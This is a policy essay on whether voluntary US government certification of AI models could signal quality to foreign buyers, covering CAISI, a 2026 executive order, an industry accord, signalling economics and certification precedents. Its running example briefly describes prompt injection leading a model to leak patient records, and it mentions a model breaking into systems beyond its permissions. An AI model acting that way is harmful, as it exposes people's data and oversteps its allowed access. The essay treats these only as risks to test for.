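# Voluntary Government Certification of AI Models and Its Value as an Export Signal

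## What a government seal on an AI model would be, and what governments do now

Voluntary government certification of AI models is a proposal for a national body to test a model at its developer's request and issue a public certificate if the model meets published requirements. The developer could then show the certificate to customers, and much of the interest in the idea concerns customers abroad. A ministry or hospital system in another country can seldom inspect an American model closely, and a certificate from a government laboratory might substitute for that inspection. The US government already promotes AI exports through its American AI Exports Program. It also tests the most advanced models, usually called frontier models, before their release, but it does so for its own purposes, and foreign buyers learn little from the results.

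### One model and one ministry

Suppose an American company offers a language model to another country's health ministry, which would use it to summarise patient records and answer nurses' questions about drug doses. The ministry's officials worry that the model might give a wrong dose, or that an attacker might get it to send out patient data by hiding an instruction in a document, a trick known as prompt injection.

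The company will claim that its model is safe and may have good tests to support the claim, but it chose the tests, ran them and decided which ones to mention. The ministry could instead ask for trial access and hire security engineers to attack the model for a month. A rich ministry might do this well, but a small one probably could not, and either would see only what the company's trial access allowed. A certificate comes from a third party with no stake in the sale, who examines the model once so that every later buyer can rely on the result. This saves much duplicated work, provided that the buyers trust the third party.

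"Testing" loosely covers several different activities. An *evaluation* is one or more tests that measure what a model does. Testers might feed it a thousand documents with hidden instructions and count how often patient data leaks. At this stage, no one has judged whether that rate is acceptable. An *audit* is an independent examination of a model, a company, or both against stated criteria. An auditor might check that the company logs every access to patient records and that its engineers repair faults on schedule.

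*Certification* adds a formal verdict from a third party that a named version of the model meets certain requirements. Someone must first write down those requirements and set a pass mark. The *seal* is the public mark that shows a certificate exists.

*Accreditation* is a formal finding that a laboratory is competent to do a particular kind of test. The health ministry has never heard of the laboratory that counted the leaks, so an accreditation body examines the laboratory's staff and methods. A seller who advertises a test by an accredited laboratory has told the ministry that the laboratory was judged competent, but not what the results were.

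A model can go through dozens of evaluations without anyone certifying it. That is roughly where American frontier models stand.

### Safety institutes and the changes at CAISI

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops ways of measuring them, whatever its official name. Several governments set out a common description of the institutes' work in the 2024 Seoul Statement of Intent. As LawAI notes in an analysis of Germany's plans for an institute, that description covers safety research, testing and guidance. It does not include certification. The institutes differ in scope. The German government's decision seems to refer mainly to how advanced models affect cybersecurity, although a junior minister has since suggested a broader scope.

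The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said that national security had served as a guise for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards."

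The institute got a third name in 2026. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that on September 29 President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. By late November, NIST's page for the institute was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, although the assessment listed there still uses the name CAISI.

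The center's duties barely changed with its newest name. The list on its current page matches Lutnick's nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI is the industry's main contact in the government for testing. It helps companies develop voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines US adversaries' systems, including for backdoors, and tracks how widely foreign systems spread.

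CAISI's remaining duty is diplomatic. It is to represent US interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, and work with NIST staff toward US "dominance" of international standards.

The health ministry is in an awkward position because CAISI, the American body best placed to certify the model, also has orders to advance the interests of the seller's country. This gives a foreign official a fair reason to ask who else has checked CAISI's measurements, though it does not make them wrong.

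### What the testing agreements cover

CAISI gets access to models by agreement with their developers. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. The agreements cover tests before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

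Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense when an examiner wants to know whether the model could help someone build a chemical weapon, because refusals could hide what it can do. But the health ministry would buy the model with its safeguards on, so it would learn very little from a test of the stripped version about whether the finished product leaks patient records.

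Some of the joint work with Britain comes closer to what the ministry needs. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute's researchers saw non-public tools and details of the companies' safeguards. In collaboration with CAISI, they looked for weaknesses in those safeguards and helped the companies repair them. The testers were at least examining the protections that customers depend on, but their aims were to inform governments and strengthen the systems, and neither aim requires a pass mark. Testers can find a weakness and the company can fix it without anyone deciding whether the product is now secure enough for a hospital.

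The public record of this work is limited. The agreements are public knowledge, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each published an account of their work with the two institutes. CAISI publishes some findings about named models, and its page links to an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai. But NIST's announcement gives only a total for the 40-odd evaluations, without listing the models or results. An official at the health ministry who wanted to know how a particular American model had done would usually have to ask the seller.

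### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump added a separate channel on June 2, 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order does not name CAISI, and it gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These agencies consult several other offices, including the Commerce Department through NIST's director.

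Under the order, the agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it. A developer with a model in progress can ask whether the model crosses the threshold, and the NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these early partners together, with the security of critical infrastructure in mind. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come before the public release, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

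Developers do not have to take part. Under the order's terms, nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* nonetheless argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, and events in the same month give that argument some support. Forlini (2026) recounts in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government used export controls in June to effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market. It then worked with the company on their security before they became available again. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI ahead of the July release of GPT-5.6.

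The two are legally compatible, because the disclaimer limits only one section of one order and leaves the government's export-control powers unchanged. But a developer that has seen a competitor temporarily lose its best products will not see an invitation to share a model as entirely voluntary. Similar pressure would make a seal less informative, since a voluntary certificate is informative partly because sellers could have chosen not to seek it.

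### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the detailed terms, and they met the August 1 deadline. The White House then kept the framework private, though observers had expected to read it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework itself. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports an official's explanation that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

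Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended briefings on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models, which the developer offers only as a service, and excludes open-weight ones. A covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the text does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. A certifier would also want near-final models, since test results from an early version may not hold for the version on sale.

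The secrecy also affects foreign governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that US allies outside the process would have to guess how it worked, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports their complaint that the largest developers know the rules while smaller and open-source ones mostly do not, although Forlini's sources said some smaller companies attended the August meeting. A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act has not yet produced the text. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director told the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project that it was withholding all 30 relevant records, which total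 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists among them a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. The exemptions the office invoked for that document include the one for classified national security information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary commitment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team verify that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the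 controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

The outside check is mainly an audit of the company. The auditor would examine whether the developer's controls catch problems such as a model breaking into systems it was not supposed to touch. That would be useful to the health ministry in the example, but a developer with excellent controls can still sell a model that is bad at drug doses. The reported terms include no common criteria, no accreditation of the auditors and no duty to publish what they find. Criteria may come later, since the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. For now, the accord creates no legal obligation. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

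### Why none of this amounts to certification

The government's tests serve a different purpose from a certificate. Under the executive order, the NSA wants to know whether a model is dangerous enough to need special handling. The tests measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a high score is a warning (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). If the seller told the health ministry that its product was a "covered frontier model", the ministry would learn that the NSA considered the product very good at breaking into computers, but not whether an outsider could trick it into giving up patient records.

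The ministry could not interpret the designation in any detail either, because the threshold is secret, and it would have to take the judgement on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts able to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have the necessary contracts and secure facilities, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The change would probably make the designation more reliable, though the process would take somewhat longer, and the result would still be a classified judgement about hacking ability.

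As of December 2026, no safety institute appears to issue certificates for frontier models. CAISI's duties include evaluations, guidelines and help with voluntary standards, but its list of duties gives it no power or instruction to certify. The British institute says its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is meant to inform governments and fix weaknesses, and does not mention a certificate. Some other countries, however, have AI seals.

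## Deciding whether a seal would tell foreign buyers anything

The health ministry in the example would learn something from an American seal only if sound models were clearly more likely to carry it than unsound ones. A model is sound here if it meets the requirement the ministry cares about, such as keeping patient records safe from prompt injection. The existence of seals elsewhere does not show that buyers learn anything from them. Economists have studied this kind of problem since about 1970, mostly for used cars, job applicants and warranties, and much of what they found also applies to AI models.

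### Why good sellers lose when buyers cannot see quality

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Akerlof's main example was used cars, but the same reasoning applies to the ministry. Suppose a sound model is worth $10 million to the ministry, an unsound one is worth $2 million, and 70% of the models on offer are sound. Because the ministry cannot tell them apart, it will pay at most their average value, $7.6 million. If a sound model costs $8 million to build and support, its developer would lose money at that price and so leaves the market. Once the ministry realizes that only unsound models remain, it will pay at most $2 million. The ministry and the developer of the sound model therefore miss a sale at, say, $9 million that would have benefited both.

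Akerlof also listed remedies that markets had already found, including guarantees, brand names and licences. The biggest American developers have famous brands, and a buyer who has used their models for two years knows a fair amount about them. A small developer with an equally sound model lacks that reputation, so it probably has more to gain from a seal.

Akerlof assumed that sellers know the quality of what they sell, as used-car dealers usually do. That assumption fits AI poorly because nobody can try every prompt, so a developer may not know whether its own model is sound. An outside test could therefore inform the developer as well as the buyer. For the same reason, buyers should not read too much into a developer's decision to apply for certification.

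### The condition for a signal to separate sellers

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) examines how a good seller could prove its quality. In Spence's model, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. The degree can be informative even if the student learned nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to earn. If a degree were equally hard for everyone to earn, either everyone would get one or nobody would, and employers would learn nothing.

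For a seal, the difference in cost comes mostly from the chance of failing. Let *B* be the extra profit that a seal brings and *c* the cost of preparing and applying. Let *s* be the chance that a sound model passes and *u* the chance that an unsound one does. Sound sellers apply and unsound sellers stay away when

*u* × *B* < *c* < *s* × *B*.

Suppose sound models pass 95% of the time, unsound ones pass 20% of the time, and the seal is worth $10 million to a developer. Any application cost between $2 million and $9.5 million would then make applying worthwhile only for developers of sound models. If unsound models pass 80% of the time, the range narrows to between $8 million and $9.5 million, and an institute would set a cost within it only by luck.

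Sellers also differ in size. A small developer with a sound model might expect to gain only $1 million from the seal, so it would apply only if the cost were below $950,000. A large developer with an unsound model and $10 million to gain would still apply at that cost. No single fee would deter the large developer without also deterring the small one, so an institute has to rely mainly on a test that unsound models usually fail.

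How much buyers can learn from the seal also depends on *B*. If foreign buyers would pay nothing extra for a certified model, sellers have no commercial reason to apply. If the government attached loans or faster export licences to the seal, *B* would rise for every seller, and sellers would submit more unsound models to the laboratory.

### What buyers infer from silence

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers can learn a lot from sellers who stay quiet. Suppose four models would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a security test, and buyers assume that any model without a published score is average, which is 60. The developer of the best model publishes its score. The average of the other three is now 50, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The average of the last two is 40, so the developer with 50 also publishes. Buyers then know that the silent developer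 has the worst model.

This "unravelling" happens only if disclosure is free, sellers cannot lie about results, and buyers know every seller could have disclosed. A voluntary seal would fall short of the first condition because developers would bear the cost of applying. If that cost is equivalent to 15 points, the developer with 50 would net only 35 by disclosing, so it does better to stay silent and have buyers assume 40. Buyers then cannot tell the two weakest models apart.

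Developers may also have innocent reasons for not seeking certification. They might not want to show a government their unreleased work, or might be unable to wait for a result. A foreign official who has never heard of the seal will infer nothing from its absence. In the first years of a scheme, the lack of a seal would probably tell buyers very little about a model.

### How much a pass should raise a buyer's confidence

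Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The numbers here are invented because nobody has measured the error rates of a certificate for frontier models. If 700 of 1,000 models are sound, and 95% of the sound models and 20% of the unsound ones pass, then 665 sound models and 60 unsound ones receive a seal. Since 665 of the 725 models with a seal are sound, a seal should raise the ministry's confidence in a model from 70% to about 92%.

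If the test is instead easy and 80% of unsound models pass, the seal goes to 905 models, of which the same 665 are sound. The ministry can then be only about 73% confident that a model with the seal is sound. It has learned almost nothing, although every certificate is genuine and the tester followed its procedure each time.

With *p* as the share of sound models, the general formula is

P(sound | pass) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*).

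The result depends far more on *u* than on *s*. Halving the share of unsound models that pass, from 20% to 10%, raises confidence from 92% to 96%. Passing every sound model instead of 95% of them raises it by less than half a percentage point. Developers will complain more about sound models that fail than about unsound models that pass, so an institute would face steady pressure to reduce the error that matters less to buyers.

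How much a pass adds also depends on how confident the ministry already was. If it was 95% confident in a famous developer, a pass on the stricter test raises that to 99%. If it was only 30% confident in an unknown developer, the same pass raises that to 67%, which is a much larger gain but perhaps still not enough for a hospital.

Allowing repeated attempts would weaken the signal. If attempts are independent, an unsound model with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries. If everyone were allowed five tries, buyers could be only about 78% confident that a certified model is sound. An institute could limit this effect by publishing the number of attempts.

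A buyer who distrusts the tester should discount the seal further. If the ministry thinks there is an even chance that the American institute passes every American model regardless of the results, a seal raises its confidence only to 79%. CAISI's instruction to represent US interests abroad makes this suspicion understandable. The ministry should still fully believe a refusal, because a tester that passes everything never refuses anyone. An institute that published only its passes would therefore withhold its most credible evidence.

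The table shows how these results change with who applies. It uses the stricter test except where stated.

| Assumption | Chance that a model with a seal is sound | Chance that a model without one is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer applies | 92% | 13% |
| Every developer applies, but 80% of unsound models pass | 73% | 37% |
| Every developer applies, but the buyer thinks the tester may pass everyone (even odds) | 79% | 13% |
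| Half of sound and half of unsound developers apply | 92% | 58% |
| Half of sound and all unsound developers apply | 85% | 60% |
| One in ten sound and all unsound developers apply | 53% | 73% |

When applicants are a fair sample of the market, low participation does not make a seal less informative, but buyers can no longer infer much from its absence. Low participation does more harm when sound developers are the ones who stay away. In the last row, a model with a seal is less likely to be sound than one without. That could happen if established developers relied on their brands and mostly weak newcomers applied.

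In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman found that websites certified by TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. Edelman blamed lax checking, which let dubious sites buy a seal to look trustworthy.

### The American AI Exports Program

Whether *B* is large for AI models depends on foreign buyers, whom the US government is already trying to win over. In July 2025, President Trump created the American AI Exports Program through Executive Order 14320 to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad before Chinese competitors establish themselves. The Commerce Department missed an October 2025 deadline for inviting proposals, and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the programme's rollout as "sometimes marred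 by confusion."

The department finally set out its terms in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Groups of companies could apply from April 1 to June 30 with a package covering hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. They did not need a buyer. The department presumed a package had enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value came from the United States. The model's owner normally also had to be at least 51% American. An American company could instead deploy and support someone else's open-weight model, but not one from a "country of concern".

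Successful applicants go on a menu that US officials show to foreign buyers. They may also get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licences and referrals for federal financing. The department guarantees none of these.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) reports 78 applications to the program, about three times what officials had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The department named the first 33 successful groups on November 16, having by then renamed the program the American SI Exports Program. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that a second round, for single deals, was to open on November 30, and that companies in it do not have to offer the full range of technology.

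Under the published terms, applicants get no credit for having a model tested. The department calls the packages "vetted" and considers compliance with the rules, the policy goals of the executive order, national security, and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, it looks for alignment with standards such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST wrote for organisations in general and not for language models. Applicants describe their own security measures. The call for proposals doesn't mention evaluation by CAISI or any test of how a model behaves.

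Salesforce's package, for example, includes its own xGen models and models from other companies. The health ministry could learn from the menu that Commerce considers the package good for American interests, but would learn very little about whether those models leak patient records. A package with an unsound model could meet the published terms about as easily as one with a sound model, so *s* and *u* in the Bayesian example are nearly equal, and a ministry that began at 70% should stay close to 70%.

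Commerce could change this without a new law by counting an independent test result in an applicant's favour under its cybersecurity factor. It would then have to watch for the problem with *B* described above, because the programme's other benefits would attract applicants who cared little about the test.

### The argument that assurance wins markets

Nguyen's *Assuring Intelligence*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, makes the commercial case for assurance, meaning independent checks that let others rely on a product. Nguyen argues that the first country to build trusted ways of checking AI will set global standards and that its companies will be able to charge more. Buyers would pay more to meet government purchasing rules and insurers' conditions, and to ease their boards' concerns about liability. Nguyen expects the market to split as a result,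 with hospitals, banks and power grids buying checked systems and unchecked ones competing on price elsewhere.

Part of the evidence comes from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly in January 2026. Within days researchers found serious security holes and more than 230 malicious packages in its official registry of add-ons, and some businesses later banned it. The episode shows that companies will drop a product once they know it is insecure, but not that they would have paid more for a certified one. Nguyen gives no measurement of such a premium for AI, so studies of how seals have affected trade in other goods are a better guide to its likely size.

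Nguyen also draws on aviation, where foreign airlines adopted American safety standards because insurers and partners asked for them. Nguyen credits the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and publishes its findings, and a confidential system for reporting near misses. Both spread information about failures, so the example is a good argument for publishing bad results but a weaker one for a scheme that would publish only a list of models that passed.

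The essay's point about China is the most awkward one for an American seal. Beijing requires approval of generative models before public release, and Nguyen argues that this certification has no value as a signal in Europe or allied markets, because purchasing officers cannot justify spending by citing a certificate that the people they answer to do not recognise. An American certificate could have the same problem. American institutions may well start with more credibility in those markets, but a purchasing officer in Jakarta or Brasília would still need a local rule, insurer or auditor that accepted the American certificate.

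### The arguments that buyers care about other things

*Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program*, from the Center for Data Innovation, notes that companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already win large foreign deals on their own. The Center, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, warns Commerce against requiring every partnership to go through the programme, since that would slow the spread of American technology.

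The filing warns about deals and does not discuss certifying models, so its warning applies to a seal only indirectly. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer could formally still sell its model without a seal. But if the disclosure argument is right, the more buyers trust a seal, the more they will suspect models that lack one. A successful seal would therefore gradually become close to a requirement, and a slow laboratory would then delay exports. An institute could reduce that risk by testing quickly, but could not remove it without making the seal less informative.

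According to the filing, countries choose partners for "capital, capability, reliability, and security" and not for shared values. This is a point in favour of certification, because a seal might give evidence of reliability and security.

Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) puts more weight on who controls the technology. It cites France, which put its national Health Data Hub on Microsoft's cloud, faced years of controversy over whether the US government could access the data, and eventually switched to a domestic supplier. A certificate of resistance to hackers would not have eased that fear, and one signed by an American agency might have made it worse. The article argues that visible American government involvement may be a liability in many countries, but that large foreign banks, telecoms companies and utilities may want security assurances that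 no ordinary commercial contract can provide. Nguyen expects assurance to matter most to roughly these buyers.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that also advised Commerce on the programme, reports similar caution among governments. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong reasons to hedge between Washington and Beijing, and many countries want American technology without depending on America. IFP recommends data centers inside the buyer's country and hardware that protects data during processing. These would address the French objection more directly than a certificate could.

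Price and suitability can also decide a purchase before anyone considers security. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) reports that Alibaba and Huawei sell "AI in a box" to customers with little technical expertise, and that Chinese open-weight models were outperforming American ones in many languages, including less widely spoken ones. A ministry whose nurses write in one of those languages might reasonably choose the model that works better in it.

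Sometimes users don't choose their AI model. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, Africa's largest phone company, Transsion, built models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones, so more than 40% of the continent's smartphone users now get Chinese AI by default. A seal could affect which model these users get only by influencing the phone maker.

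Financing is harder to compare with a seal, because Washington has less to offer than the programme's ambitions suggest. IFP estimates that the two main agencies can lend and invest about $305 billion over six years, across energy, transport and everything else they support. The largest American cloud companies were expected to invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Testing would cost far less. Nguyen suggests spending $50 million to $100 million a year on independent evaluation for defence, health and critical services. A seal might justify that cost by influencing only a few hospital and bank contracts, but it could hardly make up for a rival's cheap loan on a whole data centre.

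### Which proposals ask for a seal

None of these writers clearly proposes that a government institute test models on request and put its own seal on those that pass. Nguyen comes closest, with a plan in which NIST would write common measures, test procedures and certification criteria, and large accounting firms would carry out audits. Buyers might trust a private firm's verdict on whether a model meets a public standard more than they would trust a verdict from CAISI, though the developer would presumably be paying the auditor.

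Export promotion proposals mostly recommend security conditions. CNAS wants companies in the programme to follow national security safeguards, and none of its nine headline recommendations is for a certificate. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* favours financing, training and trade agreements combined with strong security standards. Just Security suggests making support conditional on customer checks, cybersecurity requirements and measures against chip smuggling. Several of these conditions mainly protect the United States from misuse of what it sells, so a foreign hospital would learn little from a seller's compliance with them.

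IFP calls for more testing to benefit buyers, but it would give partner countries toolkits, developed in consultation with CAISI, to evaluate American models themselves.

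## Choosing who tests the model and who signs the certificate

IFP's toolkits would leave each ministry to test models itself. With a seal, someone else does the testing, and the organisation that signs the result can be different from the one that runs the tests. A national scheme could divide the work in three ways.

Under *government testing*, CAISI's own staff would attack the model, count how often it leaked patient records and sign the certificate. Under *government validation*, the developer would hire a government-accredited private laboratory to run the tests, and CAISI would check the laboratory's report and sign the certificate. Under *private certification*, a private company would both test the model and sign the certificate. The government would approve such companies and could revoke their approval.

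| | Government testing | Government validation | Private certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Taxpayers pay, unless the institute charges fees | Developers pay the laboratories; the institute pays its reviewers | Developers pay the certifiers; supervision costs the public little |
| Speed | Depends on how many testers the institute employs | Laboratories can expand, but their reports may queue for review | Probably the fastest |
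| Expertise | Strong on national security; public salaries limit hiring | Laboratories pay market salaries; the institute still needs people who can spot a bad report | Varies by certifier, and officials may struggle to judge it |
| Classified knowledge | Yes | Only if the laboratory has clearance, or the institute runs those tests itself | Mostly no |
| Liability | Victims can rarely sue the government | The laboratory may be liable; the government mostly is not | The certifier may be liable, depending on the country |
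| Main conflict of interest | The government may want the sale to happen | The laboratory wants the developer's next contract | The certifier wants the next contract and also decides the verdict |

Classified information gives the government an advantage in only a few kinds of test. Testers may need it, for example, to judge whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon. A competent private laboratory could test most of what the health ministry wants to know without it. For instance, the laboratory could hide an instruction in a patient's file and see whether the model follows it.

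A patient harmed by a wrongly certified model would find it hard to sue the American government. In 1973 a fire aboard a Varig Boeing 707 killed 124 people. The airline and victims' relatives sued because US regulators had certified the aircraft with a waste bin that broke fire-safety rules. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government's decisions about how closely to inspect aircraft were immune from such suits. Private certifiers have less protection. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified the quality system of PIP, a company that used industrial silicone in breast implants, and French courts ordered TÜV to compensate women with PIP implants. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's similar claim in 2017, so a certifier's liability can depend on where the buyer lives.

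CAISI would not lose a client by failing a model, but its superiors can influence what it publishes. On June 26, 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI's page still linked to an assessment of a Chinese model in November. Even so, an institute that needs permission to publish cannot promise foreign buyers that they will hear about failures.

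### Government validation in cryptography

The closest American precedent for government validation is FIPS 140, a NIST security standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. NIST and Canada's cybersecurity agency have run a programme to validate these modules since 1995. A vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and sends a report to the programme. Government reviewers question the laboratory and issue the certificate once they are satisfied. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use validated modules, so vendors have a strong reason to apply even though applying is voluntary.

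In an early NIST survey of 164 modules, laboratory testing had found security flaws in almost half and documentation errors in nearly all. Vendors could fix these before certification, so buyers got a better product as well as a certificate.

This approach has succeeded partly because an encryption algorithm has one correct output for each input, so a laboratory can check millions of outputs automatically. There is no equivalent set of correct outputs for a language model. If a laboratory reports that none of its 1,000 prompt injections worked, the model may be resistant to attack or the laboratory's testers may be unskilled, and a reviewer at CAISI could not tell which from the report alone. Validation for AI would therefore require the institute to repeat some of the attacks itself.

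The government's reviewers also became a bottleneck. In 2023 and 2024, vendors often waited more than a year for a certificate after the laboratory had finished. A change of standard lengthened the waits, because vendors hurried to submit modules under FIPS 140-2 before the programme stopped accepting them, and reviewers had to learn its successor, FIPS 140-3. The programme eventually resorted to "interim" certificates, which require a lighter review and last two years instead of the usual five. Such a delay would be worse for a frontier AI developer than for a maker of encryption chips, because the developer might have withdrawn the model before the certificate arrived.

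An AI registry should give the reason whenever a certificate ends. NIST scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a "historical" list on September 21, 2026. Agencies can keep using the listed modules in existing systems at their own risk, but should not choose them for new ones. The move does not make a module less secure, yet a foreign buyer who looks it up afterward might wonder whether it failed a test.

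### Energy Star before and after the gas-powered alarm clock

Energy Star, the US government's voluntary label for energy-efficient products, once let manufacturers of most products report their own figures. By 2009 the label covered more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers, which would have been very hard to achieve with government testers.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, then tested the system covertly. Its investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites and rented mailboxes, and submitted 20 products that did not exist (GAO, *Energy Star Program*, 2010). Energy Star certified 15, rejected two and had not responded on the other three when the investigation ended. One of the certified products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Energy Star approved a monitor within 30 minutes.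 Real companies asked to buy products from two of the fake firms because those firms were on the list of Energy Star partners.

Only four of the 20 products needed an independent check. The control worked for two of them because Energy Star required verification by a firm it had chosen. For another, the investigators got around the control by falsely certifying that the product met a safety standard for ozone.

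GAO's investigation did not show that the labelled products in shops were bad, and it did not examine the checks that officials said took place after products went on sale. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009) found that almost all the labelled products in its sample met the standard, and most exceeded it, but some unlabelled products did about as well. Most manufacturers were apparently honest, and the programme had been relying on that. A label that is easy to get by lying can stay accurate for years if few people lie. But the incentive to lie grows with the label's value, and by 2010 this one came with about $300 million in rebates.

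The agencies reacted quickly. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Uncovering Flaws in the Energy Star Program*, they promised more testing, and the Energy Department subpoenaed three companies whose lamps fell short of federal efficiency standards. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes a wider overhaul of the programme's standards and certification. Since 2011, a product can carry the label only after a laboratory recognised by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tested it and a certification body has reviewed the results. The certification bodies also retest at least a tenth of the product models they certify each year.

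Energy Star thus moved from self-declaration to private certification under government oversight. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the certification body, so the conflict of interest in the last row of the table remains.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for their clients

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, measured how much that conflict can matter. The state requires many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report to the regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into groups.

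The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers assigned each of the other 233 plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the readings at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. The repeat measurements put the real share at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

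We can use these figures in the Bayesian calculation from the previous section. If 59% of plants broke the limit and auditors reported only 7% as over it, at least 88% of the violators passed. A clean report could raise a reader's confidence in a plant's compliance from 41% to at most 44%, even though every auditor was qualified and every plant had paid for an audit.

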